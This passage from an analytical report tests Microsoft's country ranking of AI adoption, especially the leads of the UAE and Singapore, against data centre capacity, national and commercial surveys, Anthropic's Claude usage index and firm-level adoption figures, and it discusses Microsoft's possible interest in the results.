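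Capacity per person is a fairer comparison than total capacity because the United States and China are so large. By that measure, Singapore has plenty despite its restrictions. Its data centres used about 70 watts of power per resident in 2020. Those in the United States used about 60 watts per resident in 2023, based on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of 176 terawatt-hours for the year. In Ireland, the figure was about 150 watts in 2024, when data centres used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity.

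| Country | Data centre power per resident (watts) | AI User Share, second half of 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 150 (2024) | 44.6 |
| Singapore | 70 (2020) | 60.9 |
| United States | 60 (2023) | 28.3 |

Singapore and the United States have similar data centre power per resident, but Singapore's AI use is more than twice as high. Ireland has about twice as much power per resident as Singapore but lower AI use. The figures come from different years, and AI use in both the United States and Singapore has grown since, but the figures would have to change a great deal to show a clear relationship between data centre power and AI use.

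Ireland and Singapore, both data centre hubs, may rank in the top four because they attracted the regional offices of American technology companies, which brought professional jobs as well as data centres. The people in those offices probably use AI a lot, but they would do so wherever the computers were. Data centres and AI use could therefore be somewhat correlated across countries even if neither caused the other.

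The attacks on AWS offer another test of whether AI use depends heavily on local data centres, because they suddenly reduced capacity in a country with very high use. Parts of the AWS region were out of service for the whole second quarter of 2026. If the dependence were heavy, the UAE's score should have fallen or at least grown more slowly than elsewhere, but it rose by 3.2 points in that quarter, compared with 1.0 for the world.

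This test is limited because AWS mainly sells computing to businesses, and the damaged sites may have handled hardly any chatbot requests. The war could also have hidden a small loss from the outages by raising AI use in other ways, for example if more people worked from home. The attacks are evidence that chatbots kept working without those data centres, but weaker evidence that local capacity never matters.

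### How local capacity could still raise use

Some organisations may be unable to use AI freely unless their data stays in the country. The UAE's central bank, for example, requires local banks to store their main customer records in the UAE. A bank under this rule may forbid staff to paste customer details into a chatbot that runs abroad, and public bodies that handle confidential files have similar concerns. Gulf News' *Microsoft ramps up $15.2b UAE investment to supercharge AI growth* reports that Microsoft's new systems in the UAE are meant to support high-security work for the public and private sectors.

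In October 2025, Microsoft said that from early 2026 it would offer certain UAE organisations a version of its Copilot assistant that processes data inside the country. That timing fits the 6.1-point rise in the UAE's score in the first quarter of 2026 better than the timing of any of the large construction projects.

The number of people involved is probably too small to explain the jump, though. The six-point rise represents about 550,000 people. Microsoft and UAE government bodies had started a programme to train 120,000 government employees, but even if all of them had begun using AI that quarter because of local processing, the score would have risen by only 1.3 points. Many of them surely used it already, at least at home. Banks and other regulated companies would have had to supply the rest, more than 400,000 new users.

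Storing data locally also takes much less equipment than running an AI model. OpenAI began to offer business customers in Singapore local storage of their conversations in 2025, and later extended this to the UAE, but the model could still answer from another country. Companies may therefore need only ordinary servers to comply with a rule about local storage, but they need local AI chips if the rule also covers processing. Singapore's data protection law generally allows companies to send personal data abroad if it remains properly protected, so local AI chips matter less to most employers there.

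Faster responses are a weaker reason. Saving a tenth of a second hardly matters when someone waits five seconds for a written answer. It matters more in a spoken conversation, where people notice short pauses, and for software that sends many requests one after another. An AI agent that contacted a distant data centre 100 times to finish a task would take ten seconds longer if each contact added a tenth of a second. But typing a question into a chatbot is enough to count as a user in Microsoft's ranking, and people in the UAE did that in large numbers without a local supercomputer.

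More computing power can also let AI companies offer cheaper subscriptions or more generous free versions. This could increase use, but not only in the country with the data centre. OpenAI can use a new site in Abu Dhabi to serve people in India, or one in Texas to serve people in Dubai.

Suppliers have another reason to encourage AI use where they have invested. A data centre loses money when its expensive chips sit idle, and a company that wants government approval to build can offer training and services in return. Microsoft paired its UAE data centres with a pledge to train one million people, and OpenAI paired Stargate UAE with a promise to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Such programmes could raise AI use before the first data centre opens.

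Microsoft made its training pledge in November 2024, so the training could have reached some people before the first ranking. OpenAI's agreement came too late to affect that ranking much. Singapore's government chooses among companies, so bidders there also have a reason to promise local benefits, but these can include research and jobs as well as wider AI use.

### Which came first

The new data centres in Abu Dhabi cannot have caused the UAE's lead. The country already ranked first in the first half of 2025, when construction of the campus was beginning. Stargate UAE's first two buildings were still in testing in December 2026, two and a half months after Microsoft published a score of 73.3 percent.

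The UAE's older data centres could have contributed to its score of 64 percent, because they were already open and may have helped companies use cloud services and then AI. Microsoft's had been open since 2019, AWS opened its UAE region in 2022, and Microsoft had installed some advanced AI chips under its earlier licences. But Qatar has had a Microsoft cloud region since 2022 and scored 38.3 percent, so such data centres explain little of the UAE's score.

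High use could also lead companies to build data centres, because it gives them a good reason to expand. When Microsoft described its UAE investment in November 2025, it cited the country's first place in the ranking and said that its challenge there was "not a risk of getting ahead of demand but keeping pace with it". The timing of the additions planned after 2025 is consistent with this explanation.

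This explains Microsoft's expansion better than it explains the 5 GW campus. Microsoft began its programme in 2023, before it ranked countries by AI adoption, and the campus is far too large for the UAE's own chatbot use. According to Geo News, the Gulf states are betting that land and cheap energy will attract large cloud companies and reduce their dependence on oil and gas. High AI use and large construction projects could both result from wealth and government ambition, without one causing the other.

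In Singapore, the government limited data centre construction, so high demand did not automatically lead to more being built, and companies took much of the new construction to Johor. AI adoption in Singapore still reached 58.6 percent in the first half of 2025, before the winners of the government's first competition to build data centres had added much capacity.

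## How the ranking compares with surveys and other usage data

Surveys and other companies' usage data support Microsoft's finding that AI use in Singapore is very high. They cover the UAE much less and give little support to its lead over Singapore. They also suggest that Microsoft's scores for Norway, Denmark and the United States are much too low, so the UAE and Singapore may not be as far ahead as the ranking implies.

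### Household surveys in Europe

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, added generative AI to its yearly household survey in 2025. National statistics offices surveyed about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU in person, by phone or online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). They asked whether people had used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot in the previous three months to create text, images, code or videos. Most countries ran the survey in the second quarter, so it covers roughly the same period as Microsoft's first edition.

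In the EU, 33 percent had used such a tool, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). Denmark had the highest share in the EU, at 48 percent, and Norway, which is outside the EU, had 56 percent. Spain had 38 percent and France 37, according to Euronews (2025). Microsoft also ranks Norway first of these four countries, at 45.3 percent, but reverses the order of the others, with France at 40.9 percent, Spain at 39.7 and Denmark at 26.6.

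The conflict between Microsoft's figures and survey data is clearest for Denmark. Misra and colleagues single out Denmark and the United States as countries that underperform for their income, and suggest that public sentiment, education or regulation might be the reason. But Eurostat's survey shows no underperformance in Denmark, where people use AI more than in any other EU country. Statistics Denmark found that 37 percent of the population used AI every week in 2025, up from 17 percent in 2024. Everyone who uses AI weekly also uses it monthly, so Microsoft's figure should be higher than 37 percent, but it is ten points lower.

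Eurostat's survey figures and the first edition of Microsoft's ranking agree moderately across Europe, with a rank correlation of about 0.55 for 17 countries that both cover. Microsoft's figure is lower in 12 of these countries, and it averages seven percentage points lower across all 17. The differences are largest in Greece (44 percent in the survey, 17.7 percent in the ranking), Denmark, and Finland (46 and 25.6 percent).

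The difference would be even larger if both sources covered the same ages. Eurostat includes people aged 65 to 74, of whom only 7 percent use AI. If this group makes up a seventh of the people Eurostat covers, excluding it would raise the EU figure from 33 to about 37 percent.

The same correction matters for Norway, which ranked third in the January report. If an eighth of the Norwegians surveyed were 65 or over and 20 percent of that group used AI, the share among younger respondents would be about 61 percent. That is slightly higher than Microsoft's figures for the UAE and Singapore in the same half-year.

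Norwegian use has also grown much faster in surveys than in the ranking. NRK's *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that 69 percent of people aged 16 to 79 had used generative AI in the three months before Statistics Norway's 2026 survey, up from 54 percent a year earlier. Microsoft's score for Norway rose 4.1 points over about the same year, to 49.4 percent.

Microsoft blends the world average into the scores of countries where few people share their data. This would hold down a high score and slow its growth, so it could cause both problems. Without opt-in rates by country, this explanation is a guess for Norway and Denmark. If it is right, part of the UAE's and Singapore's growing lead over Norway comes from Microsoft's method.

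### Why surveys often give higher figures

A survey that asks about a longer period finds more users, because it also counts people who use AI only occasionally. Suppose that 40 people out of 100 use AI every month and another 24 each have a one-in-four chance of using it in any given month. With no change in anyone's behaviour, a count for a single month would find about 46 users, a question about the last three months 54, and a question about the last year 63.

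Microsoft counts monthly activity, and this difference in time period could explain most of the 11-point gap for Norway in 2025. It can't explain the Danish result, because a weekly measure is stricter than a monthly one. The wording of Statistics Denmark's question may partly explain that result, since it mentions more products, including the writing aid Grammarly, which is not among the 19 services Microsoft counts.

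People may also overstate their use, or count the AI summaries above search results. Eurostat's wording could lead people to understate it, because someone who only asks a chatbot for facts may not think of that as creating content and would answer no.

Survey results also depend on how researchers find respondents. Many commercial surveys use online panels, groups of volunteers who answer questionnaires for small rewards. These volunteers are comfortable with technology and probably use AI more than other people do. National statistics offices usually draw people from official registers or address lists, so they also reach those who rarely go online.

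### American and worldwide surveys

Microsoft's score for the United States was 26.3 percent in the first half of 2025, but American surveys from that year mostly give higher figures. beSpacific's *How many Americans are using AI and how?* reports that 57 percent of Americans had used AI tools, including people who tried one once, according to a Census Bureau household survey from 16 to 25 June. Pew found early in the year that 34 percent of adults had ever used ChatGPT. That figure is lower partly because it covers only one product.

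The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly survey Americans aged 18 to 64, close to Microsoft's age group. In August 2025, about 55 percent said they used generative AI, nearly twice Microsoft's figure of 28.3 percent for that half-year. Using the survey figure for the United States would reduce its gap with the UAE's January score from 36 points to perhaps nine, but this compares a survey with telemetry. An equivalent survey in the UAE might give a figure well above Microsoft's 64 percent.

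Microsoft's figures are also low for rich countries as a group. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, reports that 36.8 percent of people in OECD countries, most of which are rich, used generative AI in 2025. Microsoft's two averages for the Global North that year were 22.9 and 24.7 percent, although the two groups don't contain the same countries.

Online surveys that cover many countries are less useful for checking the ranking. In the consulting firm EY's 2026 survey, 84 percent of respondents in Singapore had used AI in the past six months, the same as the global figure, according to TechNode Global. This match is weak evidence against Singapore's lead, because EY's respondents are people who answer online surveys, and most such people use AI wherever they live. The global figure cannot describe the world's population, about a third of which has no reliable internet access.

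The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey gives some support for the UAE's lead. It covered more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and 66 percent said they used AI regularly. People in emerging economies, where the survey places the UAE, reported more use than people in advanced economies, where it places Singapore. However, the emerging group also includes India and Nigeria, where online respondents differ greatly from the average resident. The UAE's migrant labourers are probably also hard to reach online.

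### Surveys in Singapore

In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the government had studied how many people in Singapore use AI. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), referred him to an annual report that covers companies and workers. The official figures therefore leave out students, homemakers and other people without a job.

The *Singapore Digital Economy Report 2025* (2025), published by IMDA, the government agency for the digital economy, reports that 73.8 percent of the workers surveyed used AI at work. The next edition gives 78 percent for 2025 and 86 percent for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026). The 2025 figures of 73.8 and 78 percent may come from different rounds of the survey.

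If four in five people of working age have a job, 86 percent of workers is about 69 percent of the working-age population. Even without counting students, that is more than Microsoft's latest score of 64.3 percent.

Other surveys in Singapore give similar or higher results. About seven in ten of the working population use AI, according to CNA's *Singapore leading Southeast Asia in AI use and adoption* (2026), which summarises a report by Google, the state investor Temasek and the consulting firm Bain. The polling company Milieu Insight surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 and over online in June 2025 and found that 80 percent used AI for personal purposes. Tech Edition's headline, *80% of Singaporeans use AI daily*, misreports this as daily use, as newspapers have done with Microsoft's figures.

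These surveys may miss many of the foreign workers who live in dormitories and work on building sites and in shipyards. Suppose such workers are a sixth of the working-age population and 25 percent of them use AI, compared with 72 percent of everyone else. The overall share would then be 64 percent. So a survey result in the low seventies and Microsoft's score could both be correct.

### Records from AI companies

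Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, publishes an index of Claude use per working-age person. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 1 percent of the working-age population and 2 percent of the use scores 2.

In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9. Anthropic ranked Israel first and Singapore second, followed by Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. In an analysis of Australian use, Anthropic reports that Singapore ranked first by February 2026, followed by Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States, Canada and Australia. The UAE was not in the September top five or the February top seven.

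The index measures how much people use one product, Claude, rather than how many people use AI. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) is based on a random sample of one million conversations from a single week in November 2025. A programmer who starts 50 conversations a week adds as much to a country's score as 50 people who start one each. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34 percent of the conversations, so the index favours countries with many software developers. That helps explain why the United States was fifth in Claude use but only 21st in Microsoft's ranking for the first quarter of 2026.

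Income probably explains some of the difference between the two leaders. Appel and colleagues find that a country with 1 percent more GDP per person has about 0.7 percent more Claude use per person. On that basis, the UAE would use about a third less Claude per person than Singapore, because its GDP per person is much lower. The researchers also exclude conversations made through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. VPNs are popular in the UAE, which restricts internet calls through apps such as WhatsApp, so excluding these conversations may lower the country's score.

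Anthropic's ranking of countries by Claude use per capita can change quickly. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) puts Australia first, with more than six times the use its population would predict. In February it was seventh, with a score of 4.1. Australia was 11th in Microsoft's January ranking and has hardly moved since. A country can therefore rise in Anthropic's ranking because Claude has become more popular there, without many more people using AI.

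OpenAI has a larger and broader group of users. When it announced an office in Singapore in October 2024, it said the country had the highest use of ChatGPT per person in the world. This claim fits Microsoft's high score for Singapore and came before Microsoft published any ranking. But it was part of a sales announcement, and a count of ChatGPT users misses people who use Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek instead.

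The World Bank, which doesn't sell a chatbot, ranked countries by ChatGPT visits per internet user. This measure favours countries where people use ChatGPT in a browser over those where they use the app or another product. Misra and colleagues see "general alignment" between the World Bank's ranking and their own results for Singapore, the United States and Canada, which is odd for the United States because their own table ranks it 23rd.

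Microsoft's data have a similar bias, towards people with Windows computers, but its measure is broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because it also counts the use of rival chatbots.

### The figures side by side

The last column of the table gives Microsoft's score for the closest period.

| Country | Source | People covered | What counts | Result | Microsoft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Eurostat | Ages 16–74, 2025 | Use in 3 months | 56% | 45.3 |
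| Norway | NRK | Ages 16–79, 2026 | Use in 3 months | 69% | 49.4 |
| Denmark | Eurostat | Ages 16–74, 2025 | Use in 3 months | 48% | 26.6 |
| Denmark | Statistics Denmark | Population, 2025 | Weekly use | 37% | 26.6 |
| Spain | Euronews | Ages 16–74, 2025 | Use in 3 months | 38% | 39.7 |
| France | Euronews | Ages 16–74, 2025 | Use in 3 months | 37% | 40.9 |
| United States | beSpacific | Americans, June 2025 | Any use so far | 57% | 26.3 |
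| United States | Pew | Adults, early 2025 | Any use of ChatGPT so far | 34% | 26.3 |
| United States | Bick, Blandin and Deming | Ages 18–64, August 2025 | Uses generative AI | 55% | 28.3 |
| Singapore | Tech Edition | Ages 16 and over, June 2025 | Personal use | 80% | 58.6 |
| Singapore | Xinhua | Workers, 2026 | Use at work | 86% | 64.3 |
| Singapore | CNA | Working population, 2026 | Uses AI | About 70% | 64.3 |
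| Singapore | TechNode Global | Survey respondents, 2026 | Use in 6 months | 84% | 64.3 |
| Singapore | Anthropic | Claude users, 2025 | Claude use per person | 4.6 times world average | 60.9 |
| Singapore | Anthropic | Claude users, February 2026 | Claude use per person | 1st | 63.4 |
| UAE | Anthropic | Claude users, February 2026 | Claude use per person | Below 7th | 70.1 |

### How well the two countries' positions hold up

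Singapore's place near the top is fairly secure. It was first or second in both Anthropic lists and first in OpenAI's 2024 announcement, and neither company's data depend on Windows or on Microsoft's scaling for phones.

Survey data also suggest that Singapore leads Norway, though perhaps by less than Microsoft's 14.5 points. In 2025, 35.4 percent of Norwegians aged 16 to 74 used AI for work, the highest share among 33 European countries, according to Euronews (2026). If 70 percent of that age group had a job, about half of Norwegian workers used AI for work, compared with 74 to 78 percent in Singapore. The surveys differ in method, but the gap is large.

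The evidence that the UAE is near the top comes mostly from Microsoft itself. Misra and colleagues note that their top five countries all appear in the top 20 of several other AI indexes, such as the Oxford Government AI Readiness Index, but these indexes do not measure how many residents use a chatbot. The UAE's place in the Claude index does not rule out very high use, because that index does not count people who use only ChatGPT.

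The UAE's lead over Singapore is more doubtful. The Claude index puts Singapore first, the Melbourne survey gives weak support to the UAE, and neither measures the share of working-age people who use AI.

An ordinary survey could settle the question. Random samples of about 1,900 people in each country would be just large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the 3.1-point lead in the January ranking, and about 200 people in each would be enough for the 9.0-point lead in the September edition. Sampling would be the difficult part, because the survey would have to reach labourers in company housing and offer questionnaires in Hindi, Urdu, Bengali and other languages as well as Arabic and English.

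Singapore's 61 percent looks plausible and may be a little low. No similar evidence supports the UAE's 64 percent. Surveys usually give higher figures than Microsoft does, but Eurostat's survey gives lower ones for France, Spain and Italy, so the UAE's true share could be higher or lower than 64 percent. Microsoft's scaling for phones could raise the UAE's score more than most countries', and 64 percent looks high for a country with many manual workers.

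The table also gives a sense of how wrong a single score can be, since Microsoft's figure for Denmark is about 21 points below Eurostat's. There is no evidence that Microsoft overestimated the UAE by that much, but if it did, the UAE's corrected figure would be 43 percent, below Norway's.

### How deeply firms and workers use AI

Rankings based on individual use and surveys of workers can both show high AI use where few companies have adopted it. According to Xinhua, 23.4 percent of small and medium-sized firms in Singapore used AI in 2025, up from 14.5 percent a year earlier, while the share among large local firms rose from 62.5 to 70.4 percent. CNA's *Singapore's digital economy grows to S$144.1 billion as AI adoption accelerates* (2026) reports that the share for all businesses is also close to a quarter, because small firms are so numerous.

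If small and medium-sized firms employ 70 percent of workers, only about 38 percent of workers are in firms that use AI. Yet in the worker survey, 78 percent used AI at work that year. At least 40 in 100 workers would then be using AI in firms that do not count themselves as users. Some of this gap may exist because the worker survey included too many office staff. But it is also consistent with employees using ChatGPT without being asked to, which is common.

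Singapore stands out less clearly for AI use by firms than for use by individuals. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, with Denmark highest at 42 percent. Teknisk Ukeblad's *SSB* reports that the share in Norway rose from three in ten to nearly five in ten in 2026. Singapore's figure may look worse because it includes very small firms, which the European figures exclude.

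The results of company surveys depend heavily on who pays for them and which firms are included. Sopri cites a study of 1,500 Singaporean firms done for Amazon Web Services, which sells AI computing. In that study, three quarters of small and medium-sized financial firms said they used AI, as did most of those in health care and manufacturing. These industries are only part of the economy, but the figures are hard to reconcile with an adoption rate of 23.4 percent for all small and medium-sized firms.

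Among firms that have adopted AI, 84 percent use off-the-shelf generative AI tools and 52 percent use AI built into software for a particular job, such as accounting, according to an IMDA release carried by AAP. Small and medium-sized firms use AI in three business functions on average and larger ones in five, most often IT, customer service and finance.

Surveys that ask workers how often they use AI can distinguish habitual from occasional use. In a 2026 survey by the payroll company ADP, 56 percent of workers in Singapore used AI several times a week and 23 percent used it daily, according to TechNode Global. Daily use was most common in firms with 250 to 999 employees, at 34 percent, and was 19 percent in both smaller and larger firms. In the United States, Gallup found in the second quarter of 2025 that 8 percent of employees used AI at work every day. The American figure is older, so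 the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

Public First's *Shaping Singapore's AI Era* sorts people in Singapore by how skilfully they use AI. It classes 29 percent as non-users, 46 percent as light users, 21 percent as intermediate users and 4 percent as "super users". Nearly two thirds of the people who use AI are light users. Super users estimate that AI saves them 4.3 hours of work a week, while light users estimate 2.1 hours. The report also finds that people who occasionally use advanced techniques benefit more than people who often use simple ones, so even the number of hours people spend using AI would be a poor measure of what a country gains from it.

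Singapore looks better in Microsoft's own survey, where 66 percent of its AI users said they were producing work they could not have created a year earlier, compared with 58 percent worldwide, according to Xinhua. The respondents were judging their own work, and the survey covered only people who already use AI.

None of these figures shows how heavily people in the UAE use AI. The Claude index depends on how much people use Claude as well as how many use it, so the UAE's lower place in it could mean that many people there use AI but few use it heavily. It could equally mean that heavy users there prefer ChatGPT.

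### Microsoft's interest in the ranking

Microsoft ranks countries whose governments are also its customers, regulators and partners. A high rank gives a government good publicity, which may make it more willing to buy from Microsoft. Microsoft also profits from the ranking's message that countries should adopt AI quickly, since it sells AI products to countries at the top and bottom of the ranking.

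Microsoft uses the ranking in its marketing. When it published its survey of Singaporean workers in June 2026, it mentioned the country's second place, and the head of Microsoft Singapore called the workforce "among the most AI-ready in the world", according to Xinhua.

Microsoft can reply that it published the formula and applies it to every country. The results also show little sign of favouritism, since a company that adjusted scores to please governments would probably have given the United States and India higher ones. Microsoft ranks the United States, its home and largest market, in the twenties. In December 2025, it announced a larger investment in India than in the UAE, and a month later it put India below the world average.

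A published formula still leaves room for bias. Someone had to choose the limit on mobile ratios, the level at which the device factor reaches 1 and the dates of the traffic data, and each choice helps some countries and hurts others. Bias can arise even if no researcher intends to favour a country. If a first version had ranked the UAE 40th, colleagues who work with its government might have asked for the method to be rechecked, while a version that ranked it first would have raised fewer questions.

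Microsoft also decides which rankings to publish and promote, so it could quietly drop one that displeased its partners without outsiders ever seeing it. The company has published four editions, including those in which Singapore's growth slowed, which counts in its favour.

Microsoft could let independent researchers check for bias by giving a university or statistics office the unpublished national inputs under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers could then recalculate the scores using other reasonable methodological choices. If the UAE stayed first in nearly all the versions, its position would not depend on Microsoft's judgement. The check would not correct errors in the data.
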